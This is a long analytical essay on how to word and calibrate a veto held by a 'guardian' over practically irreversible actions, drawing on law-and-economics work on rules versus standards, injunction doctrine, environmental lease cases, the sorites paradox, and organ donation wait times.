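Korobkin's main aim is to add psychology to the economic comparison, which assumes that people respond rationally to the law. He treats rules and standards as two ends of a spectrum. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is still a rule if courts occasionally excuse a driver who is taking a sick friend to hospital, but it gradually becomes a standard if they excuse drivers often and unpredictably. A requirement that landlords provide "habitable" flats becomes more like a rule once courts always treat a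 lack of heating as decisive.

Self-serving bias affects the choice between a rule and a standard. In experiments, people who read the same account of a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side they had been told to play. A vague standard leaves more room for this bias than a fixed rule does. Developers will tend to believe their projects are reversible and opponents will tend to believe the opposite, so more of their disputes will need a ruling. Korobkin thinks the bias may also lead people to go ahead with things a vague law was meant to stop, whereas economists had expected vague laws to make cautious people hold back too much.

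Hindsight bias makes standards harsher than lawmakers intend. People who know that an accident happened overestimate how predictable it was, and even trained decision-makers find this hard to avoid. A judge who asks whether a driver behaved "reasonably" is therefore likely to be too severe after a crash. The bias matters much less when the judge only has to check the driver's speed.

Rules also affect what people consider acceptable. Korobkin imagines a law against noise above 100 decibels. Some people turn their music down because they want to be good neighbours and the law has shown them how. Others play it at 99 decibels beside a sleeping neighbour's window, and even considerate people may come to think that 99 is fine. A line for the veto could have the same effect. A project just inside the permitted range could seem safe even though it is only slightly easier to undo than one the guardian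 would block.

Clear rules can both help and hinder bargaining. Under a clear rule, a noisy neighbour knows whom to pay for permission, but people demand more to give up something they know they own than they would pay to acquire it, and this can prevent a deal. Korobkin finds neither rules nor standards better overall. He concludes that lawmakers can only weigh the relevant factors case by case, which means using a standard to choose between the two.

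### How a veto changes the comparison

Several of these arguments are weaker for a veto or don't apply. The bargaining argument doesn't apply because a consortium can't buy the consent of everyone alive and everyone not yet born. Hindsight bias matters less because the guardian rules before anyone knows how the action turned out. But a guardian that had recently dealt with one runaway technology might overestimate the chance of another because the first comes easily to mind, an error known as the availability heuristic. A standard would give it more freedom to act on that fear.

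Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by whether a law is given its content before or after people act. A veto doesn't fit this distinction well, because the guardian has to decide what "practically irreversible" means before the probes leave, whereas a court can decide what "hazardous" means after a chemical is in the water. Kaplow observes that for licences and injunctions the difference "may be moot", because a decision comes before the act either way. That leaves the choice between deciding for a whole class of actions at once and deciding one proposal at a time.

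Rules still have one advantage, which is that people can plan around them long before they apply. The consortium behind proposal A might spend thirty years designing its probes. Under a rule, it could find out at the start whether a design was likely to pass, but under a standard it would find out before launch and after most of the spending, unless the guardian gave advance rulings on early designs. The consortium would also resist a veto more strongly after thirty years of work than when it had only a sketch.

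The rarity and variety of civilizational actions favour a standard. With five cases, the invented figures give 70 units for the standard and 130 for the rule with its cruder sorting. A rule written for wetlands wouldn't help with radio messages, and if each had its own rule, the work of writing it would serve even fewer cases. Korobkin adds that standards cope better when the right answer changes over time. If safety devices keep getting cheaper, a rule that specifies one device soon becomes outdated, while a duty to take cost-effective precautions does not. A reflection period may last for centuries, so a list of forbidden technologies would become outdated too. A rule based on restoration probability would stay useful much longer, because forecasters could account for new repair methods without changing the figure in the charter.

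Distrust of the guardian favours a rule. By the same arithmetic, the standard's 60-unit advantage over five cases would disappear if misuse added an expected loss of 12 units per case, beyond any loss from misuse under a rule. The real loss could be far higher, because the guardian answers to nobody more powerful and a single unjustified veto could hold up a whole civilization's plans. Applicants could also exploit a standard's openness if they knew more about their projects than the guardian did.

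Disagreement about values also favours a rule. Korobkin expects standards to work best when citizens and adjudicators interpret vague words in the same way and share the values behind them. Those conditions are unlikely to hold during a reflection period. To decide whether the loss of a wetland is "practically irreversible", people must judge whether a restored wetland would be close enough to the original, and that partly depends on what they value about wetlands.

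The case for a bright-line veto therefore rests more on distrust and disagreement than on economy. If people could inspect the guardian's reasoning and another body could quickly overturn its rulings, the expected loss from misuse might be small enough to make a standard the better choice. Mixed forms are also possible, but for a guardian that is appealing mainly because its power is narrow, a rule is the better starting point, as long as it states an outcome that forecasters can estimate instead of listing technologies.

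In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, the law professor Eric Posner doubts that anyone can do these sums. To apply Kaplow's model, he writes, a legislature would need to know such things as the cost of legal advice and the probability of accidents among informed and uninformed people. It could hold hearings to find out, but it would first have to decide whether hearings were worth the cost, and so on without end. If the hearings were thorough enough to settle everything, the legislature would also have learned what the rule should contain and might as well write it. Posner does not think this regress undermines economics in general, and he accepts that models can show which quantities matter. The 12 units show only that the choice depends on the expected loss from misuse, and give no idea of how large that loss would be.

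Posner thinks legislatures mostly copy earlier laws. A drafter who did the same would find two useful precedents in American law, where courts have long had to decide whether a loss would be permanent.

### Irreparable harm

A US court normally grants an injunction only if the person asking for it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. DiSarro's *A Farewell to Harms* traces this standard to a rivalry between English courts. The common-law courts mostly awarded money, while the chancellor's courts of equity could order people to stop doing something. To protect their territory, the common-law courts forced the equity courts to hear only cases of irreparable injury, meaning injury that the common law could not adequately address. The first US Congress adopted the English approach in 1789, and irreparable harm remained a requirement even after the federal courts merged the two systems in 1938.

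Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, argues that some harms count as irreparable because they are irreversible. An injunction against such a harm has option value, just as postponing the felling of the redwoods does. Sunstein extends the legal idea beyond physical permanence to discrimination and to losses of privacy and free speech, where nothing can restore the earlier position or the available remedies are not enough.

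Judges often invoke the standard, but it seems to decide few cases. Douglas Laycock, a specialist in legal remedies, examined more than 1,400 cases for *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1990) and found that courts hardly ever refuse a permanent injunction just because money would be adequate. They treat a loss as irreparable unless money can buy a replacement for the thing lost, and almost anyone who seeks an injunction can meet that test. When courts do refuse, they usually have another reason, such as undue hardship to the defendant, but cite the adequacy of money as a justification. A guardian with a mandate over "practically irreversible" actions could likewise decide on grounds the charter never gave it, then cite the charter's words as the reason.

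Laycock's finding applies mainly to permanent injunctions, which follow a full trial. He thinks irreparable harm matters more for preliminary injunctions, where a court must act before it knows who is right. Preliminary injunctions are the closer parallel to the veto, since the judge must forecast whether a later judgment could still repair the damage. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and marine mammals, the Supreme Court ruled that irreparable harm must be likely, rejecting a weaker test under which a possibility was enough. Ord's phrase "could plausibly lock in" would be closer to the weaker test.

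Courts have also made the standard more like a rule by presuming irreparable harm in some types of cases. According to DiSarro, most federal appeals courts presumed it whenever the government had probably violated someone's constitutional rights. Claimants could then skip what is usually the hardest part of their case. He argues that this presumption is wrong for some violations, which do little or no lasting damage, and he wants judges to examine the harm each time. A guardian could take a similar shortcut, such as presuming that all genetic changes are irreversible.

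The Supreme Court has rejected such presumptions for claims under ordinary statutes. One of the cases DiSarro cites, *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), resembles proposal E. Farmers had won a ban on planting genetically modified alfalfa because its pollen might carry the new gene into their crops. The Court lifted the ban, partly because regulators might allow planting only in places so isolated that the gene would be very unlikely to spread. The gene's ability to copy itself was not enough to establish irreparable harm, because the harm depended on where and how people planted the crop.

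Recent decisions have left the standard in place. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the usual test to injunctions that the federal labour board requests. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), it limited injunctions that protect people who are not parties to a case, and it accepted that the government was likely to suffer irreparable harm from overly broad orders. Both sides of a dispute can therefore claim irreparable harm. People whose project is blocked could make the same claim against the guardian, for instance if they would die before the guardian lifted the veto.

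### Oil leases and the power to stop

The second precedent, the National Environmental Policy Act, has a more concrete test. The act, which became law in 1970, requires US government agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects in advance. The study must identify any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" the project would involve. Courts later turned this phrase into a deadline by requiring agencies to finish the study before making such a commitment.

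It can be hard to say when an oil and gas lease commits the government, because signing one disturbs no land and the company may never drill. In *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), a federal appeals court considered leases in national forests in Idaho and Wyoming. Some let the government refuse any use of the surface, while others let it only impose conditions on drilling. The court held that the government committed itself when it signed a lease of the second kind, because it could no longer forbid drilling. It had to complete the environmental study before signing or keep the power to forbid drilling altogether.

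Another appeals court took the same approach in *Conner v. Burford* (1988), which concerned leases on more than a million acres of forest in Montana. The government argued that it could still control the damage by regulating how companies drilled. The court replied, in effect, that the power to regulate an activity is different from the power to prevent it.

This test is much closer to a rule than "irreparable harm" is. A judge can usually apply it by reading the lease, without forecasting how a forest will recover. It also identifies the last moment when a veto would work. For proposal A, the commitment happens once nobody can recall the probes or shut them down, which could be some time after launch. For proposal B, it happens as the message leaves the transmitter.

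The test works less well for the other proposals. Under proposal D, the government would keep the power to stop the pumps, but using it would not bring back a lost species. Under proposal C, the states would keep the power to repeal, but only as a group. The drafter would have to specify who must keep the power and whether using it would restore anything.

Courts have applied even this fairly clear test differently. In *Park County Resource Council v. US Department of Agriculture* (1987), a third appeals court allowed a lease to go ahead without a full study, partly because development of the land was still uncertain. It gave more weight to the likelihood of drilling, while the courts in the other two cases focused on the government's loss of control.

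In 2023 Congress narrowed the phrase to commitments of "Federal resources". In 2025 the White House office that oversees the Act withdrew its government-wide regulations. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what a study needs to cover, and held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate oil projects upstream and downstream of the railway. The decision did not overrule the lease cases, but agencies now have more freedom to decide how thoroughly they examine a commitment.

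Agencies can tolerate some vagueness here because the Act only requires them to study a project. Once they have, they may go ahead even if the damage will be permanent. A court that applies the phrase too broadly causes delay and paperwork, but a guardian that did the same would stop the project. Its charter therefore needs tighter wording than the statute.

### Advance instructions from a machine

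Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, two law professors, think technology will make the choice between rules and standards obsolete. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), they argue that lawmakers use both forms because information is hard to get. Lawmakers use crude rules because they can't foresee every situation, and they use standards because they would rather wait and see. If machines could easily predict the effects of an action, lawmakers would only have to state a goal. The machine would then turn that goal into specific instructions for each situation, which people would receive before they act.

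Casey and Niblett call these instructions microdirectives. A traffic light is a simple example. Drivers don't have to judge whether it would be reasonable to cross a junction, because they can follow the light. A more advanced system could give each driver a personal speed limit based on experience, weather and traffic. The instruction would be as clear as a rule and as sensitive to circumstances as a well-applied standard.

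In the worked example, low-cost prediction would remove the main advantage of a standard. Suppose it cut the cost of writing the rule from 100 to 20 and the cost of its cruder sorting from 5 to 1. The rule would then cost 20 + 2*n*, against 20 + 10*n* for the standard, and would have the lower total cost from the first case. An artificial guardian could assess a probe design within minutes and explain what would have to change, so the consortium would no longer have to wait thirty years to find out whether it could launch.

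Prediction is much harder for the actions that concern the guardian than for traffic. A model of road accidents can learn from millions of journeys, but nobody has ever released self-replicating probes or spread a heritable edit through the whole human population. Each veto would also prevent the guardian from learning whether people could have undone the blocked action, so its mistaken vetoes would rarely show up in the data.

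An instruction from the guardian's own model would also do little to limit the guardian. The applicant would know exactly what to do, but the guardian could change the answer by changing the model, and outsiders might not understand why the answer changed. For Schauer's purposes this would be discretion, however precise the instruction looked. The charter could require a fixed, public model run by an independent body, but applicants could then try designs until one passed, and the model would fall behind new methods of repair.

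Casey and Niblett leave the choice of goal to lawmakers. Lawmakers must tell a system that sets speed limits how much delay is acceptable to prevent a death, because traffic data can't settle that. Similarly, the drafter would have to give the guardian's model the caps and the lowest acceptable restoration probability. Even if the model could establish beyond doubt that the gene edit has a restoration probability of 0.40, the drafter would still have to decide whether that is high enough.

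## Placing the line in a gradual series

A restoration probability of 0.40 is neither clearly high nor clearly low, and the drafter can't decide whether it is high enough by analyzing the word "irreversible". An old philosophical argument seems to show that any line through a gradual series must be wrong. Philosophers disagree about where the argument fails, and the drafter can't get a number from any of their answers, but can get at least a rough one by comparing costs.

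### The sorites argument for "irreversible"

A sorites series is a row of cases, each barely different from the next, that runs from a case where a word clearly applies to one where it clearly doesn't. The name comes from the Greek for "heap". In the sorites paradox, one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so no number of grains makes a heap. Scholars usually credit the first version of the paradox to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997).

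The same argument works for "practically irreversible", using the caps of 100 years and 3% of a year's world output:

1. Draining the wetland, which has a restoration probability of 0.85, is not practically irreversible.
2. If an action is not practically irreversible, neither is an action whose restoration probability is 0.001 lower.
3. Therefore an action with a restoration probability of zero is not practically irreversible.

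Most people would accept the first premise. The second is hard to deny, because no forecaster could tell 0.850 from 0.849, and it would be odd if so small a difference changed what the guardian may do. But applying the second premise 850 times yields a conclusion that covers the probes of proposal A, which nobody could call back.

The argument works as well in the other direction. The probes are practically irreversible, and raising the restoration probability by 0.001 never seems to change that, so draining the wetland is practically irreversible too. An applicant could use the first version to defend any project, and a guardian could use the second to veto it. Silk's *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* gives a similar example from traffic law. A new tyre isn't bald, and no tyre becomes bald by losing one molecule of rubber, so nobody can break a rule against driving on bald tyres.

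More precise measurement doesn't help, because it only makes the steps smaller. (A developer might also take many small steps in turn, each of them harmless, but that is a way of evading the trigger and not a puzzle about words.)

### Three replies

Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen reply that the second premise is false. In their view, "practically irreversible" has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. Williamson thinks that the way people use a word determines its boundary, but no one can survey all of that use or work out how it does so. If the boundary were at 0.317, the term would apply to an action at 0.316 but not to one at 0.318. No evidence could reveal this, so anyone who classified both correctly would have been lucky. This view, called epistemicism, keeps ordinary logic intact, though even its supporters admit that it sounds implausible.

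If epistemicism is right, a guardian that applies a standard to a borderline case is guessing at a hidden fact. *May Judges Sometimes Lie?* (2007) reports that Sorensen equates such rulings with lying, because judges announce an answer they can't know. The paper replies that the judges are at most insincere in a very minor way. A numerical trigger would spare the guardian the guess. The drafter who sets the number has no reason to aim for the hidden boundary, because it depends on how people happen to talk and not on the veto's purpose.

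Supervaluationists think that usage leaves the boundary open within a range. Suppose that competent speakers could reasonably place the boundary of "practically irreversible" anywhere between 0.10 and 0.50. It is true that the probes are practically irreversible, because they count as such wherever the boundary is placed in that range. It is false that draining the wetland is, because no placement in the range would include it. For the world constitution at 0.28 and the gene edit at 0.40, the answer depends on the placement, so the claim is neither true nor false. The second premise is false because every admissible boundary falls between some pair of neighbours in the series. Oddly, this reply implies that some pair must straddle the boundary although no particular pair does.

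On this view, the drafter can choose any figure in the range without distorting the word, but needs some other reason for choosing it. The edges of the range are also unclear, since nothing makes 0.50 a reasonable boundary and 0.51 an unreasonable one. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. A review band, a range of cases that a separate body decides, would have the same problem because somebody would have to set both ends.

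Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees. "This is practically irreversible" is truer of the constitution than of the wetland, and truer still of the probes. Each step in the argument is then nearly true, but 850 such steps can lead from a truth to a falsehood. This view fits reversibility better than the other replies do. However, it is hard to justify calling a statement 0.7 true rather than 0.6, and some cases may not be comparable at all.

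The guardian also can't decide what to do from degrees of truth alone. Everett observes in *Vague Disagreements and the Sorites Paradox* that a court can't sort-of convict someone and sort-of send him to prison. The drafter would still have to decide how true it must be that an action is "practically irreversible" before the guardian may use its veto, which is the same problem of where to draw the line.

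Another reason for the drafter to fix a figure in advance is the way people judge cases in such a series. The philosopher Diana Raffman has suggested that people who classify the cases one by one switch categories at some point, and then also reclassify several cases they have just passed. A guardian ruling by feel on increasingly permanent projects might do the same. When it issued its first veto, it would conclude that its last few permissions had been mistakes, but it would be too late to withdraw them.

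### Do theories of vagueness matter to law?

In *A Little Help from Your Friends?*, Schiffer (2002) recalls accepting an invitation to a symposium on vagueness and law, hoping to apply his own theory to judges' problems. He concluded that philosophical theories of vagueness, even if true, "have nothing to offer jurisprudential concerns about ...", and that legal theorists need only a few platitudes about vague words.

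Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that vague laws give no answer in some cases, so judges can't always decide by applying the law or treat like cases alike. If Williamson were right, every case would have a correct answer, even if nobody could know it. Endicott rejects such hidden boundaries and doubts that anyone should look for a solution to the sorites. He thinks judges have a separate duty to resolve disputes, even where the law gives no answer.

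Silk's view is closer to Schiffer's. Someone who believes in hidden boundaries can still hold that the law lets a judge decide a borderline case either way, and someone who believes that usage leaves boundaries open can still hold that judges must proceed as if there were only one boundary. Whichever theory is true, a ruling on a borderline case may look arbitrary to the public and weaken its trust in the court.

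One argument Silk rejects is Scott Soames's, about a ban on vehicles in a park. Soames argued that vague wording is useful because it lets later officials decide whether the ban covers skateboards. They could keep skateboards out of the park if the lawmakers wanted to prevent collisions, and allow them if the lawmakers wanted clean air. Soames thought that a hidden boundary in the meaning of "vehicle" would rule this out, since skateboards would already be vehicles or not. Silk replies that the lawmakers' aim might be one of the facts that determine where the hidden boundary is.

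Silk's argument is convincing when applied to the charter, because no theory of vagueness would lead a drafter to choose 0.40 over 0.30. Whichever theory is correct, the charter has to specify who decides borderline cases and on what grounds.

Endicott warns that a rule with a precise number can still be vague. An Ontario regulation forbade people to catch bullfrogs in certain places unless the frog's tibia, or shin bone, was at least five centimetres long. Endicott asks about a frog with one tibia above five centimetres and one below, and about a curved tibia that measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. A trigger of 0.40 would leave similar questions open, such as what counts as a restored wetland, so some of the vagueness would move from the trigger to the measurement.

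### Two complaints about any line

People whose projects fall just short of a line at 0.40 could complain that there is no reason to put it there rather than at 0.41. They could also complain that there is no reason to put it near 0.40 rather than near 0.90. Writing a number into the charter makes the line definite but doesn't justify its position, so it resolves neither complaint.

Everett compares vague words to a thermostat, which has both a reading and a setting. The guardian's restoration probability is a reading that better forecasts could improve, but the setting depends on what people want the veto to do.

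Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines a hundred women standing in order of height and asks where the tall ones begin. Nobody can answer sensibly without knowing whether "tall" means tall enough to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball. He argues that American courts often demand such answers anyway. For example, jurors may have to decide whether a reckless killing was manslaughter or murder without being told how long a sentence each verdict would bring. To avoid this mistake, the drafter should work out what happens after a veto and after a permission before drawing the line.

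### A formula for the region

Let *B* be the cost of blocking an action. Let *L* be the loss if the guardian allows an action that people then can't undo. Let *q* be the probability that they can't undo it, which is one minus the restoration probability. Blocking costs *B* every time. Allowing costs *L* with probability *q*, so on average it costs *qL*. The guardian should therefore veto an action when *qL* is greater than *B*, which puts the line at

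q* = B / L

Suppose, with invented figures, that *B* is 60 and *L* is 100. The line is then at *q* = 0.6, a restoration probability of 0.40, which is exactly where the gene edit falls. The expected loss is 0.6 × 100 = 60 if the edit is allowed and also 60 if it is blocked, so the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

If cases are evenly distributed between *q* = 0 and *q* = 1, a guardian with the line at 0.6 allows six cases in ten, at an average loss of 30, and blocks the other four, at a loss of 60 each. The expected loss per case is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42, the lowest any line can achieve. Blocking everything would mean a loss of 60 per case and allowing everything a loss of 50, so the best line saves 8 units per case compared with having no guardian.

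If the drafter mistakenly puts the line at 0.65 instead of 0.60, only the cases between those values, one in twenty, get a different result. The guardian allows them at a loss of between 60 and 65 each, when blocking them would have meant a loss of 60. The average excess is 2.5, which adds 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 to the loss per case. If the drafter misplaces the line by 0.2, one case in five is affected, with an average excess of 10, which adds 2. Misplacing the line by *d* adds *Ld*²/2, so an error four times as large adds sixteen times as much loss.

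It therefore matters little that nothing favours 0.40 over 0.41. Near the line, blocking and allowing lead to almost the same average loss, even if many cases fall there. With the line at 0.65, the guardian can't lose more than 5 extra units on any single case.

The choice of region matters far more, and it depends on the ratio of *B* to *L*. The next table keeps *B* at 60 and changes only *L*.

| *L* | Line in terms of *q* | Lowest restoration probability allowed | Share of evenly distributed cases blocked | Proposals blocked |
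|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 14% | Probes, radio message |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 40% | Probes, radio message, constitution |
| 300 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 80% | All except the wetland |
| 6,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99% | All five |

If *L* is 60 or less, the guardian should never use its veto, because even a certain permanent loss would be no worse than blocking. If *L* is 6,000, the guardian should block nearly everything. Suppose a drafter thought *L* was 100 when it was 6,000, and so left the line at 0.6. The expected loss would be 1,104 units per case, compared with about 60 under the right line. Getting the second decimal place wrong in a line at 0.40 would add far less to the expected loss.

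The argument about the region is thus about how bad a permanent mistake would be compared with a blocked project. People who think humanity's future is at stake will set *L* very high. When *L* is 6,000, the best line is hardly better than a total ban, since a ban would add only 0.3 units of loss per case. These people disagree with an applicant about *L*, and they could argue about decimals without addressing that disagreement.

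### What the formula leaves out

The most serious simplification is that every action has the same *L*. The radio message may do no harm, while the probes could deprive other people of whole galaxies, yet the guardian blocks both at the same line. Also requiring serious stakes would exempt trivial actions from the veto, but the guardian would still treat a grave loss and a catastrophic one alike. Separate lines for different classes of action would fit better, but would make the charter longer and lead to more disputes about which class a project belongs to.

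*L* is also an average over good and bad outcomes, because people may be glad of a permanent change. An *L* of 100 could represent a one-in-ten chance that later generations regret the action, with a loss of 1,000 units if they do. Estimating *L* therefore requires a judgment about what people will come to value, which the reflection period is meant to work out.

The formula counts a reversed loss as zero, so it omits both the cost of restoring the wetland and the decades without it. It suits a guardian who cares only about averages, whereas a more cautious guardian would accept a higher average loss to avoid the worst outcomes. It also treats every veto as equally harmful, though blocking a cure is worse than blocking a monument.

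The line also depends on how long a veto lasts. Kolber points out that one family may "ground" its children for a day and another for a month, and that it would be foolish to compare what earns a grounding in each without noticing the difference. A veto that lapses after a month probably does much less harm than one that lasts a century. If *B* fell to 6 and nothing else changed, the line would move to *q* = 0.06 and the guardian could block anything with a restoration probability below 0.94. But a shorter veto also protects people for less time, so its benefit shrinks too unless the guardian can renew it. If a drafter copied a threshold from a charter with a different length of veto, the reasons for that threshold would not apply.

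### Errors in the estimate

Mistaken forecasts do more damage than a slightly misplaced line. Suppose the guardian's estimates of restoration probability are right on average and their errors follow a normal curve with a standard error of 0.10, so about two-thirds of them fall within 0.10 of the truth. An action with a true restoration probability of 0.50 should pass a line at 0.40, but the guardian will block it whenever the estimate is more than one standard error too low, which happens about 16% of the time. An action at 0.60 has about a 2% chance of being blocked by mistake. The gene edit, at exactly 0.40, has a 50% chance of being blocked.

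An error in an estimate has the same effect as moving the line by the same amount for that case. Over evenly distributed cases, a standard error of 0.10 therefore adds about 100 × 0.10² ÷ 2 = 0.5 units of loss per case, four times the loss from misplacing the line by 0.05. A drafter with a limited budget should spend it on better forecasts before debating whether to put the line at 0.40 or 0.45.

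An error of 0.10 is optimistic for actions that nobody has tried. Errors may also lean in one direction. If the guardian's forecasters tend to be pessimistic about repair, their estimates will be too low, and the guardian will in effect apply a stricter line than the one in the charter.

### Wrongful blocking can be permanent too

American judges have used a similar formula to decide whether to issue a preliminary injunction. *Irreparable Benefits* (Lichtman 2007) describes Judge Richard Posner's version. The judge multiplies the probability that the plaintiff will win by the irreparable harm the plaintiff would suffer without an injunction, and the probability that the plaintiff will lose by the irreparable harm an injunction would do to the defendant. If the first product is larger, the judge issues the injunction.

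A guardian that followed Posner exactly would count the cost of blocking only when the action proved reversible. It would veto when *qL* was greater than (1 − *q*)*B*. With *B* at 60 and *L* at 100, the line would move from *q* = 0.6 to *q* = 0.375, and the guardian would veto the gene edit by a wide margin. Posner's version suits a court, because a defendant who was going to lose the case had no right to carry on, but it suits the guardian less well, because people lose the benefits of a blocked project whether or not they could have undone it. The guardian should therefore count *B* in full.

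Lichtman argues that Posner's formula leaves out half of the errors. A wrongful injunction does irreparable harm to one side and may also give the other side a gain that no later ruling can take back. In his example, a patent holder stops a rival's research for several months, and the court then finds that the research was legal all along. The rival has lost the time, and the patent holder has enjoyed protection it had no right to. A wrongful veto could have the same effect. If the guardian mistakenly blocked one consortium's probes, another consortium might use the delay to gain a permanent lead.

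*B* therefore has to include permanent losses, such as deaths from an inherited disease that the gene edit would have prevented. Teams also break up and skills disappear, so lifting a veto may not revive the project. If these losses raise *B* from 60 to 80, the line moves to a restoration probability of 0.20, and the rule now allows both the gene edit at 0.40 and the constitution at 0.28.

Lichtman concedes that permanent gains and losses are hard to measure. He advises courts to rely mostly on their prediction of who will win, which they make fairly well. A court that always sided with the likelier winner would make the fewest mistakes, though some of them might be terrible. The guardian would do the same by drawing its line at 0.5, with an equal penalty for allowing an irreversible action and for blocking a reversible one. That is a reasonable fallback if nobody can say whether *B* or *L*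 is larger, but not if a permanent mistake could be a hundred times worse than a blocked project.

### Picking the exact figure

A slightly misplaced line causes a small loss on average, but a large one for an applicant who ends up on the wrong side of it. Kolber calls a law "smooth" if gradual changes in what people do lead to gradual changes in what happens to them, and "bumpy" if a tiny change can have a drastic effect. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine. The Supreme Court ruled that this counted as "using" the weapon in a drug crime, which carried a minimum sentence of thirty years. Kolber criticises the Court for drawing that line without discussing the sentence. A veto is as bumpy as a rule can be. At a restoration probability of 0.39, blocking a project saves the world one unit on average, while the applicants lose the whole project.

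They are entitled to a reason for the exact figure, even though it matters little to anyone else. One possible reason is a natural break in the series. Everett cites an argument that a heap begins at four grains, the fewest that can form a cone, with three at the bottom and one on top. Some actions have a similar break, such as when signing an oil lease gives up the power to forbid drilling, or when a signal can no longer catch the probes.

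Restoration probability has no such break in general, but the cases may leave a gap. None of the five proposals falls between the gene edit at 0.40 and the wetland at 0.85. Moving the line from 0.40 to 0.60 would affect only the gene edit, and blocking it loses as much as allowing it. The move would also cut the guardian's chance of misjudging the gene edit from 50% to about 2%, given a standard error of 0.10. But five cases are too few to establish a gap, and a sixth could easily fall inside it. If future proposals are evenly distributed, the move loses 2 units per case.

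A line may also be placed at a particular figure because that figure stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who need to coordinate often settle on an option because each expects the others to notice it. Strangers who have to meet in New York without arranging a place might all go to the main railway station. Such options are called focal points, and Schelling also used them to explain limits in war. Both sides can recognise a limit of "no gas", whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much and where.

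The public needs to coordinate in a similar way to notice when a guardian oversteps. A guardian that moved its line from 0.40 to 0.43 would attract more attention than one that moved it from 0.37 to 0.40, because people remember round numbers. Everett gives everyday examples, such as the body mass index of 30 at which doctors start to call a patient obese. If the formula gave 0.37, rounding it to 0.40 would raise the expected loss by only 0.045 units per case. A focal point is a good reason to choose 0.40 over 0.37, but it can't justify choosing 0.40 over 0.90, which is just as round.

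### The wait before organ donation

Doctors draw a line of this kind in organ donation. When they withdraw life support from a dying organ donor, the heart stops, and surgeons may remove organs only after a doctor has declared death. For a short time the heart might restart by itself (autoresuscitation), so doctors wait for a fixed "no-touch" period before they declare death. A longer wait reduces the chance that the heart could still have restarted, but the organs deteriorate in the meantime.

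Countries require doctors to wait 2 to 20 minutes after circulation stops before declaring death, according to *Dilemmas concerning heart procurement in controlled donation after circulatory death*, and a European working group agreed on five minutes in 2013. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* reports that a team in Denver waited three minutes before declaring the death of the first infant whose heart it recovered, then cut the wait to 1.25 minutes for the next two on the advice of an ethics committee. James Bernat, an American neurologist, objected that the minimum wait was an empirical question, which doctors could answer conclusively only after observing many hundreds of patients.

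The early evidence was thin. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* describes a study of 73 donors in which no heart restarted during a five-minute wait, and a pilot study in which none restarted after 89 seconds. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* cases, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. For 73 donors, that limit is about 4%. In a 2021 study of 631 patients by Dhanani and colleagues, no heart restarted after 4 minutes and 20 seconds, which puts the probable rate of later restarts below about 0.5%. That interval is nearly three times as long as the pilot study's, so a line based on the pilot alone would have been too early.

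Five minutes is a round number just above the longest interval that Dhanani and colleagues observed, but doctors had chosen it by expert consensus before those data were available. The data also don't explain why some countries wait two minutes and others twenty. Part of the difference probably comes from how people weigh lost organs against the risk of a premature declaration, which is again the ratio of *B* to *L*.

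How long doctors should wait also depends on the type of case. Hearts have been reported to restart more often, and after longer intervals, when doctors have tried and failed to resuscitate the patient. *Ethical Issues in Uncontrolled Donation After Circulatory Determination of Death*, a 2025 review of donation in such cases, cites a conclusion that the risk of a restart is extremely low after ten minutes and that continuous monitoring would detect one. France and Spain nevertheless wait five minutes in these cases.

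These figures all concern hearts that restart by themselves. Doctors can sometimes restart a heart after much longer, so critics deny that the loss of circulation is irreversible after five minutes. *The ethics of donation and transplantation* cites a Spanish study of patients whose resuscitation began 10 to 20 minutes after their hearts had stopped. Although 81% of them died before leaving hospital, the rest survived. If "irreversible" means that nobody could restart the circulation, the wait should be far longer than five minutes.

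Many doctors replace "irreversible" with "permanent". *International guideline development for the determination of death* treats the loss of circulation as permanent once the heart can no longer restart by itself and nobody will intervene. The loss can therefore be permanent even if people could still reverse it. *Should We Allow Organ Donation Euthanasia?* notes that irreversibility then, awkwardly, depends on a decision not to resuscitate.

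The drafter faces the same choice with the world constitution. Repeal would require few resources, so the constitution is not strictly irreversible, but it will probably be permanent. Restoration probability is closer to permanence because it measures what is likely to happen, so using it lets the guardian block the constitution. But an applicant may then raise a project's restoration probability just by promising to reverse it, so forecasters must judge whether to believe the promise.

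The guardian will never have evidence like that of Dhanani and colleagues. If *L* is 6,000, the guardian should allow an action only when the chance that people can't undo it is 1% or less. By the statisticians' rule of thumb, it would take 300 similar actions, all undone, to show that the chance was that low. At five hearings a century, that would take six thousand years, and the guardian would have to allow all 300.

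## Checking how the guardian could stretch the trigger

With so little evidence about how such actions turn out, the guardian would judge new proposals largely by comparing them with ones it had already judged. That could lead to mandate expansion, in which the guardian comes to treat more as within its power without a formal change to its charter. This could happen even if the guardian never knowingly broke the charter and each ruling looked reasonable beside the one before.

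### How one veto leads to the next

Suppose the charter says only that the guardian may block "practically irreversible" actions, and nobody else rules on borderline cases. The guardian vetoes the probes of proposal A, which are a clear case. Years later, someone proposes an action that is slightly easier to undo, and the guardian vetoes that too, to treat like cases alike. The second veto then becomes the precedent for a third.

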